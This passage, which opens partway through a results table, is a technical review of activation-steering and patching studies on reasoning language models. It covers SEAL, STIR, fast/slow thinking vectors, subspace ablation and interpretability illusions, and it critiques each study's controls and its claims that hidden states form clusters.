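| 1.5B | Greedy | 67.0 | 78.0 | 4,526 | 3,154 |
| 1.5B | Sampling | 79.9 | 81.6 | 4,021 | 2,976 |
| 1.5B | Run by Shi and colleagues | 72.0 | 62.0 | 4,688 | 5,458 |
| 7B | Greedy | 85.8 | 89.4 | 3,389 | 2,661 |
| 7B | Sampling | 89.7 | 91.3 | 3,334 | 2,695 |
| 7B | Run by Shi and colleagues | 85.2 | 85.0 | 2,760 | 3,189 |

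Switching the 1.5B model from greedy decoding to sampling improved its accuracy more than SEAL did, probably because greedy decoding lets small models get stuck in loops. SEAL may help for the same reason, since Chen and colleagues say it prevents endless rechecking. With sampling, SEAL raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 under greedy decoding, though it still made solutions about a quarter shorter.

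When Shi and colleagues ran SEAL, it lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 10 points and made its solutions longer. This suggests that the effect is fragile, though it is not a clean replication, because they were testing a competing method and may have used different settings.

Chen and colleagues report no test with random directions. They did test a vector that weakens execution steps, and it cut the 7B model's accuracy from 85.8% to 65.0%. So not every steering vector improves accuracy, but many other directions might still improve it by breaking loops.

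The comparison with a penalty on words is more informative. Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable raised the 1.5B model's greedy accuracy to 76.6%, achieving most of SEAL's gain. However, the penalised model expressed more of its reflections in other words, while steering reduced those reflections too. This is good evidence that the vector affects the tendency to reflect, not just the choice of two or three words.

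SEAL's vector *S* depends only on two averages, and the two halves of a single round cloud also have different averages, so the vector is not evidence that the steps form clusters. SEAL also adds *S* to states that already belong to execution steps, which moves them past their own group by the full distance between the groups. If the method worked by moving states into the execution cluster, it would be odd for it to move so many out of that cluster.

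### Steering away from failure

Shi and colleagues argue that a single vector cannot suit every stage of a solution, so their method, STIR, builds a library of vectors. The model attempts each training problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward for being correct and a small penalty for length. At each blank line, STIR averages the hidden states of the best attempts and those of the worst attempts, and stores the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. When the model later reaches a similar state, STIR tries several stored vectors for a few tokens each. It scores them mainly by similarity and past reward, adjusts for the model's confidence in the trial text, and applies the best one or none.

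The paper contains t-SNE plots of the averaged states for MATH-500 and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with arrows from failure to success. The failures form groups. Shi and colleagues conclude that different kinds of error occupy different regions, and that the arrows' consistent directions confirm that the vectors lead from error to success.

Nobody labelled the errors, and each point is an average for one problem at one place in the solution, so the groups could equally reflect which problem the model was solving or how far it had got. The arrows are also weak evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve directions. Cosine similarity between the original vectors would have tested the claim properly.

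The steering itself produced modest gains on the two plotted benchmarks.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.0 → 74.8 | 4,688 → 4,297 | 50.0 → 51.4 | 668 → 629 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2 → 88.0 | 2,760 → 2,638 | 75.4 → 76.8 | 580 → 591 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 65.8 → 67.5 | 872 → 984 | 75.4 → 77.2 | 263 → 259 |
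| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.5 → 75.5 | 731 → 778 | 78.2 → 80.4 | 279 → 254 |

The paper's headline gains are larger, averaging up to 7.5 points over six benchmarks. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than three quarters of the average gain comes from three small sets of competition problems. All scores on two of these sets are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each has 20 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 5 points.

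Shi and colleagues do not report a test with random directions of equal size either. Their closest control replaced the contrast between good and bad attempts with random sampling, and the 7B reasoning model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Without the short trial of each vector, accuracy fell further, to 81.0%, which is worse than with no steering, so the benefit depends heavily on the trial step. A fair control would put random vectors through the same trials, because choosing among several disturbances might help wherever they came from.

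Two other results count against the idea that each kind of error has its own region and its own correction. Choosing stored vectors by past reward alone, ignoring variety, lowered the score on MATH-500 by only 0.7 points, though it lowered the score on one of the small competition sets by 16.6 points, or about five problems. Libraries built from mathematics problems also helped with general questions. The vectors may partly encode something general, such as brevity, which the reward favoured.

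### Steering between fast and slow thinking

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by observing that the shortest solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tended to start with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". They call these two styles fast and slow thinking. Forcing the model to start with "To" made its output 5.4 times shorter on average, but the model lost about 40% of its accuracy.

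To find a matching direction, they collected a fast and a slow solution to each of about 6,000 problems, keeping only pairs in which both were correct. They cut the solutions in each pair to openings of similar length, recorded the hidden states at the last token, and ran PCA on the differences within pairs. On held-out pairs, the direction separated fast solutions from slow ones almost perfectly in the later layers. They then added the direction to the later layers at every token. The table shows the results for the 7B model, where positive strengths mean faster thinking. AIME 2024 is a set of hard competition problems.

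| Strength | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 94.0 | 4,538 | 52.9 | 15,843 |
| −4 | 94.1 | 4,194 | 55.4 | 15,145 |
| 0 | 92.9 | 3,404 | 52.5 | 12,451 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 2,785 | 50.4 | 10,943 |
| 8 | 89.4 | 2,233 | 53.3 | 8,736 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 1,411 | 41.7 | 6,233 |

Length changes steadily with the vector's strength in both directions, which would be surprising if the vector merely disrupted the model. This trend is better evidence of control than a comparison at a single strength.

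The direction may still partly encode writing style. Lin and colleagues also derived it from the first token, where the contrast is little more than "To" against "Okay". Steering with that version at strength 8 shortened answers to graduate-level science questions by 21%, compared with 40% for the main version.

They report no tests of random directions. They did randomise the timing in a version of the method that varies the strength during a solution, replacing the rule for choosing between fast and slow with coin flips. Accuracy on MATH-500 was almost the same (93.4% against 93.7%), but solutions were 24% longer. This supports their timing rule but does not test whether other directions would work.

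The smooth change in average length also seems to count against the idea of two modes, since we might expect a jump at some steering strength if the model had a fast mode and a slow mode. But the average could still change smoothly if stronger steering moved more and more solutions from one mode to the other. Plotting the lengths of individual solutions at each strength would settle this. Two separate peaks whose sizes changed with strength would suggest two modes, while a single peak that moved gradually would suggest continuous variation.

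### Ablation and patching with shams

Wang, who argues that hidden-state trajectories should be the default object of study, also reports intervention experiments on two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each setting, Wang looked for a subspace (a set of directions) in the hidden states that predicted success early and consistently across search methods. Wang then removed this subspace in one test and patched it from a correct solution into an incorrect one in another.

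A further test compared the damage from corrupting the written text while preserving the hidden-state subspace with the damage from ablating the subspace while preserving the text. The table averages the results for the three models, in percentage points. A positive number in the last column means that ablating the subspace did more damage than corrupting the text.

| Setting | Ablation | Patching | Sham gap | Subspace against text |
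|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems, no required steps | −9.4 | +7.0 | 3.9 | +5.6 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | −8.6 | +6.3 | 3.4 | +4.9 |
| Generated problems, required written steps | −4.7 | +2.9 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| HotpotQA | −5.0 | +2.7 | 1.6 | −1.9 |

The paper is inconsistent about the shams. Its main text describes the ablation and patching figures as differences from matched shams, but its appendix lists a separate, much smaller sham gap. If that gap is the difference between the real ablation and the strongest sham, the sham alone lowered scores by more than 5 points on both kinds of ordinary problem. More than half of the ablation's damage would then come from disturbing the model at all.

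The remaining effect still supports Use better than steering does, because it concerns values that the model itself produced. The effect depends on the task. For HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, the model had to write a search plan that determined what it could retrieve, so corrupting the plan did more harm. On MATH-500, in a setting that allowed searching and checking many solutions, extra computation beat both the hidden-state and written-text methods, and it beat the stronger of the two by 3.4 points. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, no approach won consistently. Wang assigned the tasks to these categories in advance to test this pattern, so the results show that the balance between hidden states, written text and extra computation can shift, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

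None of this concerns clusters. The subspace could matter just as much if the states varied smoothly along it.

### When patching misleads

Patching can give a false answer if researchers search for whichever direction produces the desired effect. In the three-entry example, suppose the search finds the diagonal between *a* and *b*, so that *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The baker state lies at 1/√2 along this direction and the umbrella state at −1/√2. Patching the umbrella's position into the baker state changes it from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and *y* becomes −1, its value for the umbrella question.

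The model does not normally use this direction to tell the questions apart, even though the patch looks perfect. No later layer uses *a*, and *b* never varies. The patch works because it copies part of the difference between the questions from *a* into *b*. Ablating the diagonal is also misleading, because it changes the baker state to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which sets *y* to 0, just as ablating *c* does.

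Makelov and colleagues call this kind of result an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and report that it also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. They criticise methods such as distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it has the predicted effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition would then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

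The arithmetic above shows that such a direction can exist, but not how often a search finds one in a real model. Wu and colleagues may be right that this depends on the training method. In the example, patching *a* and *b* separately reveals the problem, because neither has any effect alone. Wu and colleagues' objection is a reason not to treat every failure of this kind as proof of an illusion.

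The dispute matters less for SEAL than for subspaces found by searching for an effect. SEAL's vector is the difference between two averages, so it has no component along any direction where those averages are equal. In the example, the difference between the average arithmetic and commonsense states is (2, 0, 2), so adding it to a state does not change *b*.

### Checking groups against the next step

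Another approach is to find groups first and then test whether they predict what happens next. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises each sentence of a model's reasoning in four numbers. These measure how widely the hidden states of the sentence's tokens are spread, how far the average state has moved since the previous sentence, whether it is still moving in the same direction, and how uncertain the model's predictions are. A small added network, the controller, uses these numbers to determine which earlier sentences stay available to the language model and when the reasoning should stop.

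Gong and colleagues clustered the four-number summaries and found that the choice of earlier sentences and the probability of stopping varied by cluster. They say this supports the view that internal states govern effective reasoning.

Comparing groups with later behaviour is a good idea, but here the result was almost guaranteed. For a summary *m*, the controller computes the probability of stopping as

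P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*m* + *b*)))

Two clusters with centres *m*₁ and *m*₂ will therefore differ in this probability unless *w*·(*m*₁ − *m*₂) happens to be zero. The same is true of groups that K-means cuts from a single cloud of points.

The controller also makes these decisions in place of the language model. When Gong and colleagues fixed one of the four numbers at its average, the controller's first choice of sentence changed in 26.5% to 56.2% of cases, depending on which number they fixed. Fixing the measure of spread while two models solved problems lowered their accuracy by 6.7 to 22.5 points. These interventions show that the controller uses its inputs, but not that Llama or Qwen would use the same information without it.

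A better test would remove the controller and measure whether the clusters predict the model's next step better than the text and position do. The study of gpt-oss-20b playing a small game came closer because it compared groups of sentences with changes in the model's decisions and controlled for position.

### From a useful direction to useful groups

A cluster is a property of many states, but a model processes one question at a time, so the empty space between two clusters cannot affect its answer to the baker question. That answer can depend on whether later layers respond in much the same way to all the states in one region and differently to the states in another.

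A researcher could move the baker state towards the umbrella state in ten equal steps and record how the model answers at each step. If its approach changed gradually, that would count against two distinct modes. A sudden switch would be harder to interpret, because it could happen even without separate clusters. In the three-entry example, the model switches when *y* passes zero, and would do so even if ordinary questions produced values of *y* throughout the range from −1 to 1.

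Patching whole states between many pairs of questions would be a more direct test. Some pairs would come from the same group and others from different groups, with the distance between states matched across the two kinds of pair. This is often possible because distances in high dimensions tend to be similar. A patch carries over the other question's numbers and wording, so the researcher would have to record which method the model uses rather than whether its answer is right. If the groups matter, patches between groups should change the method much more often than equally large patches within a group. SEAL, STIR and the thinking-speed study steered models without making this comparison.
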